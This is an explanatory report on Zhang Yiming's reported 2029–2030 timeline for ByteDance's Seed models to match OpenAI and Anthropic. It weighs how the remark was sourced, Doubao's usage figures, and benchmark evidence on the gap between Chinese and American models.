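# Zhang Yiming's 2029–2030 target for ByteDance to match OpenAI and Anthropic

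## ByteDance, its Seed models and Zhang Yiming's role

ByteDance is a Beijing technology company best known for the video app TikTok and its Chinese counterpart, Douyin. It also runs Doubao, China's most popular AI assistant, and builds AI models in a research division called Seed. In November 2026 Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed people, that co-founder Zhang Yiming had told ByteDance's AI staff they could compete with OpenAI and Anthropic but would not match them before 2029 or 2030. The American companies OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, are the main examples of frontier labs, companies whose best models are among the most capable in the world.

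Zhang and a friend, Liang Rubo, started ByteDance in 2012 in a rented apartment in Zhongguancun, a technology district of Beijing, according to Fortune. Their first hit was Toutiao, a news aggregator. Douyin, TikTok and the video editor CapCut came later, and by March 2026 Caixin Global's *In Depth* (2026) put the company's value at $550 billion. ByteDance therefore already had money and a huge audience when it came to AI.

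### Seed, Doubao and Seedance

The names Seed and Doubao are easy to confuse, partly because ByteDance mixes them itself. Seed is both the research division, which Openflows dates to 2023, and the family of models it builds. Bloomberg reports that the division has about 1,000 researchers and engineers, while the Financial Times, cited in Entrepreneur's *From TikTok to Frontier AI*, puts it at about 2,000 people. Doubao is the assistant app, which runs on Seed's language models. But ByteDance also sells the current model to other businesses as "Doubao Seed 2.1" through its cloud arm, Volcano Engine, and Chinese reporters often write "the Doubao model" when they mean Seed's.

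Seedance, Seed's video model, makes clips from a description or pictures. It works inside CapCut and Doubao, according to *ByteDance joins AI elite in race to perfect world models*, a Bloomberg article in The Star. The image and video app Jimeng and the agent-building platform Coze also use Seed models.

In a letter to staff on 8 December 2026, whose text appears in 大厂日爆's *字节梁汝波发全员信* (2026), Liang wrote that Doubao, Jimeng and the cloud model service draw on one shared base, from computing and data up to training methods and payments. The quality of a Seed model can therefore help or hold back all of these products at once.

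### Zhang's position

Zhang has stayed out of ByteDance's daily management since Liang took over as chief executive in 2021, according to 陈 and 阳 (2026) in *张一鸣罕见现身，字节要干把大的*. He also has no formal place in Seed's chain of command. In the December letter, Liang made himself head of the division and listed nine people who report to him.

Informally, Zhang has regularly joined the reviews and discussions of Seed's core technical team since the second half of 2025, according to the Chinese news outlet The Paper, which 陈 and 阳 cite. A Douyin employee told 陈 and 阳 that Zhang is usually abroad and that staff hardly ever see him, but that AI is the department he cares about and deals with most.

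The claim that Zhang gives half his time to Seed is more striking but has a weaker source. Xu Xin, founder of the investment firm Capital Today, made it on a podcast while urging the head of another company to spend less time on management and more on technology, and she cited Zhang as a model. 钛媒体's *张一鸣为什么把50%的时间给了Seed？* then based an essay on the remark. Her figure was a round number given in passing, and it probably means "a lot" rather than exactly half.

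In September 2026, Bloomberg's sources said Zhang was personally overseeing a new model that generates interactive virtual worlds, coordinating business units across the company and putting computing capacity behind the project. ByteDance did not respond to Bloomberg's request for comment. If the sources are right, Zhang's target date for catching up with the frontier labs comes from someone who follows the work closely and can direct staff and computing capacity to it, though he is not the executive formally responsible for it.

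### How a large language model is made

Most of the arguments about that date turn on how companies train these models, so the process is worth going through in order.

A large language model is a program that continues text. Engineers cut the text into tokens, usually words or parts of words. Given a sequence of tokens, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Those probabilities depend on the model's parameters, which are adjustable numbers. At the start of training the parameters are random, so the predictions are worthless.

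Pretraining is the first and largest stage. The model works through a very large body of text, predicting each token from the ones before it. The training program compares each prediction with the token that came next. The penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token, so it is close to zero for a confident correct prediction and large for a confident wrong one. The program then shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have reduced the penalty. After trillions of tokens, the model has learned grammar, many facts and a fair amount of reasoning, because all of these help it predict text.

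ByteDance is in the early stages of training a model with as many as 10 trillion parameters, three times as many as Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, according to the Financial Times report in OODA Loop's *ByteDance targets mega AI model nearing Anthropic’s Mythos*. One of the newspaper's sources said that pretraining typically takes three to six months. Parameter count is the usual measure of a model's size, but a model with ten times the parameters doesn't necessarily take ten times the computing to run, because many large models are mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their parameters for each token.

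A pretrained model can continue a document, but it is not yet much use as an assistant. Developers turn it into one through post-training. They fine-tune the model on worked examples of good answers, then have it attempt tasks and reward successful attempts, a method called reinforcement learning. Much of this work now aims to produce agents, which use tools such as a browser or a code editor to carry out tasks with many steps. ByteDance is developing a personal agent under the code name Spell. Personal agents carry out such tasks for one user across many apps and services, often in the background.

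Training text comes mostly from people, but a growing part is synthetic data, which models write. Distillation means training a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. If a company has a rival's model solve 100,000 programming problems and then trains its own model on the solutions, it gets some of the rival's skill for a small fraction of what that skill cost to develop. The solutions are synthetic data, and using them is distillation. If the company's own model writes the solutions instead, they are still synthetic data, but the company has taken nothing from a competitor. This distinction matters for ByteDance because Zhang has told Seed not to lean on distillation, while the company says openly that its current model helps to synthesise training data for fine-tuning.

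### The language models up to Seed2.1

According to Caixin Global, ByteDance launched its first Doubao foundation model in May 2024 and updated it four times in 2025. An April 2025 research paper listed by ByteDance covers Seed-Thinking-v1.5, a step-by-step reasoning model. Seed1.8, which focuses on agents, followed on 18 December 2025.

The next generation, Seed 2.0, came out on 14 February 2026. ByteDance's *Seed 2.0 Official Launch* (2026) presented it as a model for complex real-world tasks. The *Seed2.0 Model Card* (2026) lists long-tail knowledge, meaning facts that rarely appear in text, among the problems the team had tackled. It also reports that Seed 2.0 trails Claude considerably in coding and Google's Gemini clearly in long-tail knowledge. Models learn rare facts mainly in pretraining, so the gap with Gemini is consistent with Zhang's reported complaint that Seed's pretraining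 data is too small, but it is equally consistent with the model having too few parameters to hold those facts.

Seed2.1 followed on 23 June 2026, in a larger version (Pro) and a smaller one (Turbo). ByteDance promoted it as reliable for office work and programming. In *Seed2.1 Officially Released* (2026), the company reported the highest score on GDPVal, which tests how well models do real work tasks, and on MobileWorld, which tests whether a model can operate a phone by tapping and typing. It called the model "competitive" on ProgramBench, which asks for whole programs from scratch, on the computer-use test OSWorld and on a test of frontier scientific research. In a company announcement, that word usually means another model scored higher. Several of the other tests are ByteDance's own. A preview version came eighth in an outside ranking, Code Arena's table for building web interfaces, in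 which people compare the results.

ByteDance also wrote that there was still "room for improvement in the most challenging open-ended tasks" and in solving cutting-edge research problems. Companies seldom volunteer their weaknesses, so this admission is probably more trustworthy than the winning scores. The gaps are significant because frontier labs now compete on long, open-ended work and original research.

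Bloomberg reported in November that Seed had no language model near the top of the main global rankings and had not released a major language update since June, according to the summary in IT之家's *消息称字节跳动发力智能体赛道，计划推出类似Meta Muse的AI助手* (2026). Hsiao (2026) reported in *ByteDance's new "watch and listen" AI signals a broader Chinese push* that Seed did release SeedRealtime on 5 August, a model that watches, listens and speaks at the same time. ByteDance called it the industry's first large-scale deployment of its kind. But in text, the company is chasing Chinese rivals as well as American ones. The Information's *ByteDance CEO Takes Direct Control of AI Division* names Moonshot AI and DeepSeek.

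In 2025 ByteDance published the weights of a model family called Seed-OSS, contrary to IT之家's summary of Bloomberg, which said that Seed had not opened its model weights to developers. Weights are a model's parameters, and publishing them lets anyone download, run and adapt the model. UMass Unity, a university computing cluster, lists on its *ByteDance* page a copy of Seed-OSS downloaded on 6 October 2025 from the company's account on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. That account also offers smaller research models, including versions of Alibaba's Qwen with an add-on for handling long texts. ByteDance pretrained Seed-OSS on Chinese-made chips, according to Yicai Global's *ByteDance Trains AI Models on Chinese Chips, Shuns Shortcuts*.

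The strongest Seed models remain closed. Customers can use Seed2.1 only through Doubao or Volcano Engine, whereas Moonshot and Alibaba compete with open weights. Outsiders can test Seed2.1's answers but cannot inspect its weights.

### Doubao's users and Seedance's rank

Doubao nonetheless leads the Chinese consumer market. Caixin Global put its monthly users at 227 million in December 2025. The research firm QuestMobile counted 382 million in June 2026, against 167 million for Alibaba's Qwen and 130 million for DeepSeek, according to 三言财经's *机构：豆包上半年月活超3.8亿，跻身全网APP前16* (2026). QuestMobile's count for September was 419 million, according to 观点新媒体's *QuestMobile报告称AI应用入口大战接近尾声 豆包DeepSeek月人均使用超65次* (2026).

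Usage per person is less favorable for ByteDance. In September the average user opened Doubao 72 times, down 6.1% from June, and spent 132.5 minutes in it, down 7.8%. That comes to under two minutes a visit. Both figures rose for DeepSeek, and its average user now spends slightly longer in the app, at 136.7 minutes.

Doubao leads among consumers but not in office work. QuestMobile's October figures, in 界面's *QuestMobile：AI办公月活规模近2亿，千问办公多端月活第一* (2026), put Doubao's office product at 19.3 million monthly users, behind Qwen's at 46.7 million and Tencent's WorkBuddy at 36.7 million. The model may not be the reason. According to 钛媒体's essay, Alibaba and Tencent combined their office products before ByteDance did, and Tencent's models are weaker than ByteDance's. Similarly, Doubao's consumer lead is good evidence of distribution and product design, but rather poor evidence of how Seed would do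 on a hard research problem.

Doubao's popularity has not made it profitable so far, either. In the first half of 2026 it took in less than a million yuan a day (about $140,000), while its computing could cost tens of millions, according to a report by the Chinese outlet LatePost that 陈 and 阳 cite. ByteDance added paid plans in June, at 68 to 500 yuan a month. But its internal estimate, based on July usage, put revenue from the model business as a whole at $4 billion a year. By June its models were handling more than 180 trillion tokens a day, a figure that counts what they read and write for users, not pretraining data.

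Video is where Seed's models themselves can claim to be among the best in the world. Seedance 2.0 appeared in February 2026, and *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership* gives its standing on two public rankings. On Arena it narrowly led in making video from text, with 1,460 points to 1,444 for Alibaba's HappyHorse-1.0. If the points work as they do in chess ratings, that gap means viewers would prefer Seedance's clip about 52 times in 100, and Arena still marked both scores as preliminary. On the other ranking, by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, HappyHorse came first in three of four categories and Seedance second. It is therefore fairer to call Seedance 2.0 a joint leader than the leader. By August ByteDance had moved on to a successor for 30-second clips, which it presents in *Seedance 2.5*.

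In March 2026, ByteDance halted the worldwide rollout of Seedance 2.0 to strengthen its copyright safeguards, after users made videos with recognisable film characters and Hollywood objected. ByteDance has still done better with Seedance than with its language models. Bloomberg credits Seedance's strength to the company's enormous stock of video. If that explanation is right, ByteDance's best model comes from the one field in which it has more data than almost anyone else.

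## What Zhang told the AI staff, and how it is known

Zhang gave the 2029–2030 date at an internal meeting for ByteDance's whole AI team, and two news organisations reported it, citing unnamed sources. Bloomberg published first, on 11 November 2026, under the headline "ByteDance Prepares Muse-Like Agent in Push to Close AI Gap". The Paper's reporter 范 (2026) followed a day later with *张一鸣谈字节AI*, citing several people with knowledge of the matter.

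### The meeting

Zhang spoke to researchers, engineers and support staff, according to IT之家, which summarised the Bloomberg article at length. IT之家 and The Paper say only that the meeting took place recently. Zhang repeated a warning about distillation that he had given Seed in July, so the meeting came after that. If he made the comparison with Muse himself, it also came after Meta launched that agent in September. The best guess is October or early November.

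Two summer meetings are easy to confuse with this one. In late July, Zhang told the Seed team to avoid distilling competitors' models, as 陈 and 阳 reported. TechNode's *Zhang Yiming Says ByteDance’s Seed Team Won’t Rely on AI Distillation* (2026) also dates those remarks to July. On 6 August, Liang Rubo told all of ByteDance's employees that the company would keep developing its own language models and accept being behind in the short term, according to 吕's *张一鸣定调坚持自研后，字节开了一场全员会* (2026). These reports do not mention 2029 or 2030.

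Neither IT之家's summary nor The Paper's article includes a comment from ByteDance, but the company's executives have backed part of the message elsewhere. At another internal meeting in August, Liang endorsed Zhang's line on in-house development and disputed only the outside theory that ByteDance had adopted it under external pressure. Zhu Wenjia, who has a leading role in post-training ByteDance's models, later spoke publicly at a ceremony for the company's scholarship winners. Zhu said that artificial general intelligence was still in its opening stage and that a company taking shortcuts now might struggle to get near the upper limit of intelligence. 王 (2026), in *事关AI大模型，字节罕见发声！*, reported the speech on 5 December and called it a rare public account of ByteDance's models.

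These statements make it quite likely that Bloomberg's sources described Zhang's position on distillation correctly. They don't help confirm the date, which still comes only from unnamed people.

### Whether The Paper had its own sources

If The Paper found its own sources, two newsrooms have separately confirmed the date. If it reworked Bloomberg's story, there is only one report.

The article appears to rely on separate sources. 范 wrote that the information came from several people, and credited "foreign media" only for a different item, the model with up to 10 trillion parameters. The Paper had previously cited ByteDance insiders when reporting Zhang's internal remarks, so it plausibly had its own sources at the company. The article also includes a line missing from IT之家's summary of Bloomberg, that ByteDance should measure its models against the international first tier.

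The wording is a reason for doubt. Tech商业's *张一鸣最新定调* (2026), a contributor's commentary published on the website 钛媒体 at 10:34 on 12 November, credited Bloomberg for the news. Its key sentence is almost identical to The Paper's, down to the same Chinese phrase in quotation marks for "at the earliest 2029 or 2030". Two writers using separate sources would be unlikely to write the same sentence, particularly if one was translating from English. 第一财经's *张一鸣再发声谈字节AI* (2026) carried The Paper's text at 15:05, but the original may have appeared earlier in the day, so the times don't show who borrowed from whom. 范's description of the meeting and much of the sentence about the 10-trillion-parameter model also match wording in IT之家's summary from the evening before.

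Most likely, The Paper had a Chinese version of Bloomberg's story and asked its own contacts whether it was right. That would make its article weak confirmation of the story, and it shouldn't count as an independent account of what Zhang said.

The quoted phrase may well be a translator's wording rather than Zhang's. Zhang presumably spoke Chinese, Bloomberg reported the remark in English, and Chinese outlets translated it back. IT之家 gave the same remark without quotation marks and in different Chinese words, roughly "at least have to wait until 2029 or 2030".

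### The five statements

Five statements about ByteDance's AI work come up in the coverage. The table compares IT之家's version of the Bloomberg report with The Paper's.

| Subject | Bloomberg, through IT之家 | The Paper |
|---|---|---|
| Competing with OpenAI and Anthropic | ByteDance is able to | ByteDance is able to |
| Matching them | At least 2029 or 2030 | 2029 or 2030 at the earliest |
| Seed's pretraining data | Several orders of magnitude smaller than the top US rivals' | Still too small beside the top foreign companies' |
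| Distillation | ByteDance should not rely on it too much | Only a remark from an earlier meeting, against using other people's outputs |
| New agent | An assistant like Muse, planned for the coming weeks | No mention |

The first statement commits Zhang to very little. A company can compete for years without drawing level, and it would be odd for a founder to tell his researchers that they could not compete. 田 (2026), in *小K快评：张一鸣的“差距说”，到底差在哪里？*, read the statement as an attempt to steady the staff, and "at the earliest" as a way to lower short-term expectations. That is a guess about motive, but it fits the July meeting, where Zhang had asked Seed to give up some short-term gains for long-term goals. If he was asking staff for patience, he had a reason to name a distant year, so the date may not be his private forecast.

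The two versions differ widely on data. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so "several" means that rivals have at least a hundred times as much, while "too small" could describe a dataset half the size of theirs. The Paper's sources might have remembered a milder remark, but the softer wording could just as easily be loose paraphrase. InternetUA's *ByteDance розробляє нового ШІ-агента для конкуренції з OpenAI та Anthropic* (2026), which credits Bloomberg, also says only that Seed's models train on less data. The stronger version is therefore the better guide to what Bloomberg's sources claimed, though not necessarily to the real gap.

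The two reports also rank the data problem differently. IT之家's summary lists it among the matters that most need attention, while The Paper calls it the one that most needs attention. The view that data is the main thing holding Seed back therefore relies on The Paper's wording, which is less well sourced.

Reports of Zhang's remark on distillation range from a limit to a near-ban. IT之家 reported that he warned against relying on it too much, while Tech商业 reported that he said ByteDance should not rely on it at all. TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly plans AI assistant similar to Meta’s Muse* (2026), which took the story from IT之家, reports that he urged the team to "rely less" on distillation, which implies that Seed was already doing some. The reports from the summer are stricter. 吕 wrote that ByteDance would not use distillation to speed up its models, and that Seed had added technical checks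 to stop researchers from training on other companies' outputs. Zhang probably repeated this stricter rule in the autumn and the later reports weakened it in paraphrase, but it is possible that he softened the rule himself.

Only Bloomberg's report and the stories based on it mention the agent. IT之家 says Zhang presented the plan at the meeting, but its opening paragraph attributes the timing, "the coming weeks", to Bloomberg, so the schedule may come from Bloomberg's sources and not from his talk. The project had already been reported on 30 September, when TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly tests standalone Doubao personal assistant app* (2026) described tests of a personal assistant tied to Doubao. On 24 November, 13 days after the Bloomberg story, ByteDance opened an assistant called Xiaodou to invited users, according to TechNode's *ByteDance opens invitation-only beta for Xiaodou personal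 AI assistant* (2026). That release fits the reported schedule, which is modest evidence that Bloomberg's sources knew the company's plans.

Zhang does not use the name Spell in any of these accounts. A Serbian summary of the Bloomberg story, *ByteDance razvija AI asistenta kao konkurenciju Metinom Museu* (2026), notes that the product's official name was still undisclosed. The name Spell comes from other reports, and linking it to the agent Zhang described is an inference, though a reasonable one.

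### An earliest date or a goal

"At the earliest" means that ByteDance will not match OpenAI and Anthropic before 2029 or 2030, and that it may do so then, years later or never. A goal would be a date by which the company means to have succeeded.

If ByteDance draws level in 2033, Zhang's earliest date would have been right, but the company would have missed a 2030 goal by three years. If it draws level in 2028, it would have beaten the goal, and the earliest date would have been wrong. Both readings fit only if parity arrives in 2029 or 2030, which is probably why people confuse them so easily.

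The lower bound was almost certainly in Bloomberg's report. It survives in IT之家's "at least", in Tech商业's "at the earliest" and in the Portuguese "no mínimo" of Jornal 24 Horas' *ByteDance prepara agente de IA para competir com Meta, OpenAI e Anthropic* (2026). Several of the Chinese headlines kept it as well. Elsewhere it got lost:

- IT之家's opening paragraph has ByteDance aiming to *narrow* the gap with the top American labs in about three years. That is a goal, but a much easier one than parity, and IT之家 attributes it to the company.
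- TechNode dropped the qualifier, so that Zhang simply "estimated it would take until 2029 or 2030".
- Jornal 24 Horas wrote that catching up could take "up to" three years, which puts parity no later than November 2029. A few lines further on, it gives 2029 or 2030 as the minimum. The same article thus has both an upper and a lower bound.
- The headline on 范's article at the science news site 科学网 shortens the range to "at the earliest 2029" and leaves out Anthropic. In Chinese, as in English, a reader can easily take that as "as soon as 2029", which sounds like a promise.

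The closest either report comes to a goal is The Paper's line about measuring up to the international first tier, which has no date. Calling 2029–2030 Zhang's "target" therefore goes beyond his reported words. He is reported as saying only how long the work will take at a minimum, so nobody could fairly accuse him of breaking his word if ByteDance were still behind in 2031.

Zhang probably meant that parity becomes a realistic possibility around 2029 or 2030. People who give an earliest date usually expect a later one, so a strict reading of his remark would put his own best guess after 2029, perhaps well into the 2030s. But a strict lower bound would normally be a single year, and "2029 or 2030" sounds more like a rough estimate with a warning that it could take longer.

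Neither report explains what would count as matching the frontier labs. IT之家 describes the target as reaching these companies' level, and The Paper describes it as drawing level with frontier technology. The natural reading is that ByteDance would have to equal whatever OpenAI and Anthropic have built by 2029 or 2030, which requires it to improve faster than they do until then. If the target instead meant the level of late 2026, ByteDance could reach it in 2029 and still be about three years behind. Neither report mentions Zhang naming a benchmark, a ranking or a kind of task. Without one, people could disagree even afterwards about whether ByteDance had caught up.

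### What reporters and commentators added

Much of what readers now associate with the meeting is background that journalists added. IT之家's summary takes the 10-trillion-parameter model from an August Financial Times report. It also mentions a plan to invest up to $70 billion, without attributing the figure to Zhang. Tech商业 wrote more cautiously that ByteDance had *discussed* spending up to that amount on AI infrastructure in 2026. Neither outlet reports Zhang citing the model or the money as a reason to expect parity by any date.

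The description of Seed also comes from the reporters. They judged that it lacked a place near the top of the global rankings, and noted that in October it became the first large Chinese AI lab to set up a separate safety and alignment department, with about ten core researchers. IT之家 and Tech商业 also name Wu Yonghui, whom Zhang had recruited from Google DeepMind in 2025, as Seed's head. Liang took over from him in December.

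Tech商业 followed the reported remark about the data gap with its own explanation, that ByteDance faces copyright problems and other barriers in collecting high-quality text from around the world in many languages. Less than two hours later, 杨 (2026) reused the passage almost word for word in *张一鸣：字节有能力与 Anthropic 和 OpenAI 竞争，但追平前沿最早要到 2029 年*. According to the summary attached to 杨's page, Zhang himself named limited access to multilingual text as a reason for the delay. Neither IT之家 nor The Paper reports him explaining why the dataset is small.

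That summary also presents the data gap as the main reason for the 2029–2030 date. Tech商业 had similarly linked the timetable to the data gap and the Seed team's low starting point. The theory is reasonable, but IT之家's summary and The Paper's article both report the date and the data problem as separate remarks. Zhang may have meant that more data would bring the date forward, or he may have been listing one problem among several.

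## Three views of whether ByteDance can catch up

People who know the field well disagree about whether ByteDance can meet a date like Zhang Yiming's. ByteDance's leaders admit that Seed is behind and expect patient in-house work to close the gap. Zhang Chi, a former Seed researcher, thinks the gap is getting wider. Several outside analysts think the best Chinese labs have almost caught up already. If so, 2029 would look late, and ByteDance's lag would be a problem with the company rather than with Chinese AI in general.

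### The leaders' case for patience

Liang Rubo told employees at the companywide meeting on 6 August 2026 that Doubao was still competitive and Seedance was at the technological frontier, but that ByteDance's language models had fallen further behind the leading overseas ones. Caixin Global's *ByteDance Accepts AI Gap, Sticks With In-House Models* (2026) attributes this account to people familiar with the meeting.

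Liang's use of "further" shows he accepted that ByteDance would lose more ground for now by working in-house, in exchange for a stronger technical foundation.

Zhu Wenjia has since made a similar case in public. In the scholarship speech, whose text 王 reproduced on 5 December, Zhu conceded that ByteDance was not leading the current wave and that its gap with the frontier labs was fairly large. Zhu attributed the gap to the labs' head start, research knowledge, engineering experience and ample resources. By the second half of 2024, they had bet on test-time compute, letting a model work longer on a problem before it answers. AI coding then improved faster than ByteDance had expected.

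Zhu hopes ByteDance can catch up mainly by building larger models. Zhu argued that small models can do well on everyday tasks but hit a low ceiling on rare and difficult ones, so ByteDance should put its limited resources into a much larger base model for the next Seed generation. Zhu said this is why the company has not bought stakes in other developers of general-purpose models.

ByteDance has also done some original research. In late 2024 its researchers proposed Hyper-Connections, a design that gives a model several parallel streams for carrying information between its layers instead of one. Zhu said it made mixture-of-experts models converge 1.8 times as fast in training, and that DeepSeek developed the idea further and used it in its V4 model. A rival's adoption of the idea is decent evidence that Seed's researchers can do frontier-quality work.

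Zhu gave less evidence that the plan is working. Zhu said Seed's pretraining loss, the average penalty for wrong predictions, had fallen fairly quickly this year, but that the frontier labs had also made fast progress in pretraining. Outsiders can't compare Seed's loss with OpenAI's or Anthropic's. Zhu hoped to catch up with them soon but named no year. The audience was young researchers, whom ByteDance would presumably like to hire, so some optimism was to be expected, and the admission of a large gap is more believable.

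The commentator 田 read Zhang's date as a way to cool short-term expectations among ByteDance's own staff, so that they would stop treating downloads, rankings and launch events as proof that they had overtaken anyone. 田 also warned that OpenAI and Anthropic will keep advancing. To judge whether the long-term talk is sincere, 田 suggested checking whether ByteDance keeps paying for data, people and basic research, and whether it can tolerate a period without impressive rankings. This is a sensible test of sincerity, but a company could pass it and still fall further behind.

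### Zhang Chi's case that the gap is widening

Zhang Chi worked on mathematics and coding at Seed for about a year from early 2025, then left for an assistant professorship at Peking University. In an April 2026 interview for Into Asia's podcast episode *A Year Inside ByteDance's AI Lab*, Zhang Chi rejected the premise that Chinese models were catching up: "I guess the gap is getting larger, very sadly."

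The main reason given was a feedback loop. American models are good enough that people use them for important work, and those users' reactions become training data for the next model. Chinese models started out weaker, so people trusted them with less, and the developers learned less from their users. A modest early lead can then grow even if the leading developers never have better ideas than the others. Doubao's huge audience doesn't obviously refute this, because visits are too short for users to give it long tasks such as a day's programming.

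ByteDance's slower training cycle adds to the problem. Zhang Chi had heard that Google could complete a full round of pretraining and post-training in three months, while ByteDance probably needed half a year. At those speeds, Google would complete two more rounds a year than ByteDance. Zhang Chi said the Google figure was a rumour, so the ratio could easily be wrong. But Zhang Chi had worked inside the company, which gives more weight to the broader claim that Seed was iterating too slowly and that chips were a large part of the reason.

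Zhang Chi also claimed that benchmark scores overstate how good Chinese models are. At Seed, each team leader was responsible for particular benchmarks, and falling short on one could hurt an employee's evaluation. This led to "benchmaxxing", or working to raise test scores without making the model much more useful. By December 2024 Seed believed, by its own standard, that it had caught up with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Then the team saw from DeepSeek's work that Seed's model wasn't good enough. Zhang Chi said that every big Chinese technology company now has a model that roughly matches the American frontier on paper, but found none of them practical for research work and used American coding agents instead.

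Several facts weaken this testimony a little. Zhang Chi's team began almost as a side project, aimed at doing well at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and did not run Seed's main training. Zhang Chi had also found the company's engineering dull and left to pursue other methods. The interview predates both Seed2.1 and the strongest Chinese models of the summer. Zhang Chi said that colleagues and students were also pessimistic, but that the heads of Zhipu and MiniMax, two listed Chinese AI companies, would not be.

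The claim about benchmarks has some outside support, however. One way to check for benchmaxxing is to give models a new test that nobody has had time to train for. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* includes tasks for AI tax agents, and counts an attempt as a pass only if it meets at least 95% of the grading criteria. Claude Sonnet 5.5 did best, at 10.8%, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed 4.8%. The best Chinese entry, Hy4 Preview, scored 1.6%, while Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max passed none.

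Such a strict threshold exaggerates differences, since a model that is slightly worse than another on every criterion can score zero while the other gets a few passes. One of Google's smaller models also scored only 0.8%. Even so, Kimi K3 ranks near the best American models on better-known tests, and a score of zero here is roughly what we would expect if Zhang Chi is right.

Liang and Zhang Chi both said that ByteDance's models had recently lost ground. They differ on whether patience will reverse that. Zhang Chi's feedback loop is a reason to think it won't, because every year ByteDance spends behind makes catching up harder.

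### Kimi K3 and the case that Chinese labs are close

The opposite view gained most of its support from the release of Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters that Moonshot announced on 16 July 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that analysts had not expected a Chinese model as powerful as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 until early 2027. Artificial Analysis (2026) judged K3 comparable to Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, behind only Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. K3 also came first on the firm's test of automating office software, with 53%.

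K3 beat every American model in Code Arena's ranking for building web interfaces, scoring 1,679 points to Fable 5's 1,631, according to The Decoder. American officials and executives had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to twelve months behind, but Axios headlined its 2026 article *China just erased America's AI lead*. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, made as strong a claim as anyone, titling his report "China has caught up in frontier AI", according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.*

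Another Chinese model, Zhipu's GLM-5.2, had topped a global ranking for agentic coding a month before K3's release. Bloomberg Intelligence calculated that the performance gap between Chinese and American models fell to 6% in June, from 9% in May and an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3% by October.

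This argument is uncomfortable for ByteDance because Moonshot is a start-up from the same city, under the same American export controls, with far less money. If Moonshot can build the third-best model in the world in 2026, then being Chinese doesn't explain Seed's position, and a company as rich as ByteDance should not need until 2029 to catch up.

The percentages are the weakest part of this case. Stanford's AI Index put the gap at 2.7% in April, Caixin Global (2026) reported, and Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 9% a month later. The figures differ because the two organisations measured different things, and a percentage difference between two scores depends heavily on the test. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems, K3 got about 39% right, less than half the score of some OpenAI and Anthropic models, which got close to 90%, The Decoder reports.

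The British and American government institutes that test AI models, UK AISI and CAISI, also found K3 significantly weaker at hacking than the newest frontier models (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). In Moonshot's own published results on 35 benchmarks, K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 but Fable 5 on only 12, by scaling01's count in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026).

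The estimates in weeks have a different problem, which is that they don't count from the date when any rival first reached the same level. Analysts told Shen (2026), in *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*, that K3 could narrow the gap to "weeks". The figure isn't absurd, because K3 was about as good as Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had released seven weeks before. But Opus 4.8 was not the first American model at that level, so the gap is longer than that. The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, put K3 at least four months behind the best closed models, with a median guess of six. thezvi also thought K3 was "somewhat distilled". If that's right, Moonshot relied partly on distillation, which ByteDance has ruled out.

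### The gap in points and months

The research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which GPT-5 scores 150. Since September 2024, the world's best score has risen by about 14 points a year. The table compares the best Chinese and American models on five dates when a Chinese lab had just taken the lead within China, using Epoch AI's scores as of 1 September 2026.

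| Date | Best Chinese model | Best American model | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1, 139.7 | o1, 142.7 | 3.0 |
| 25 July 2025 | Qwen3-235B-Thinking, 144.8 | o3-pro, 147.5 | 2.7 |
| 1 December 2025 | DeepSeek-V3.2, 146.5 | Gemini 3 Pro, 153.1 | 6.6 |
| 20 April 2026 | Kimi K2.6, 151.0 | GPT-5.4 Pro, 158.6 | 7.6 |
| 16 July 2026 | Kimi K3, 157.3 | Claude Fable 5, 162.5 | 5.2 |

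Most of these scores are uncertain by two or three points either way, so small differences in the last column aren't meaningful. The gap's growth from about three points to about seven is probably real, though, and it happened while Zhang Chi was at Seed. When the podcast came out in April, "the gap is getting larger" was a fair description of the previous year, but K3 later closed part of the gap.

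The gap in points can be converted into months by measuring the time between the American frontier reaching K3's score and K3's release in July. On Epoch AI's trend line, the frontier passed K3's score of 157.3 around 10 February 2026, which puts K3 five months behind at release. The first actual model to exceed that score was GPT-5.4 Pro, on 5 March, which makes the gap a little over four months. Uncertainty in K3's score alone means the five-month estimate could be anywhere from three to seven months. Qwen 3.8 Max, released in August, was about six and a half months behind by the trend line.

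These results fit with other estimates. Britain's AI Security Institute found that leading Chinese open-weight models were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months for most of 2025, NDTV reported. In an older comparison, with data up to December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had lagged by an average of seven months since 2023.

The gap can shrink in months while growing in points, which explains some of the disagreement between Zhang Chi and the optimists. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models in early 2026 were four months behind the closed frontier on average, and eight points behind. At the usual pace of 14 points a year, eight points would take seven months. But the frontier rose by about eight points between October 2025 and March 2026, so a few months of lag covered more progress than usual.

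This may have happened again in the autumn. The *Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026 gave Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 174, almost 17 points above K3. Moonshot has released Kimi 3.1 Pro since K3, so the gap is presumably smaller. But a Chinese model would have needed to gain more than 11 points in four months to keep the gap at its July size.

Seed is harder to place because Epoch AI's table contains no ByteDance model. The best direct comparison comes from Code Arena, where ByteDance reported 1,539 points for a preview of Seed2.1 in June. K3 scored 140 points more a month later. If the points work like chess ratings, people comparing web interfaces would prefer K3's to Seed2.1's about 69% of the time, and Fable 5's to Seed2.1's about 63% of the time. Seed2.1 is clearly behind on this test, but the test covers only one skill, and K3 is unusually strong at it.

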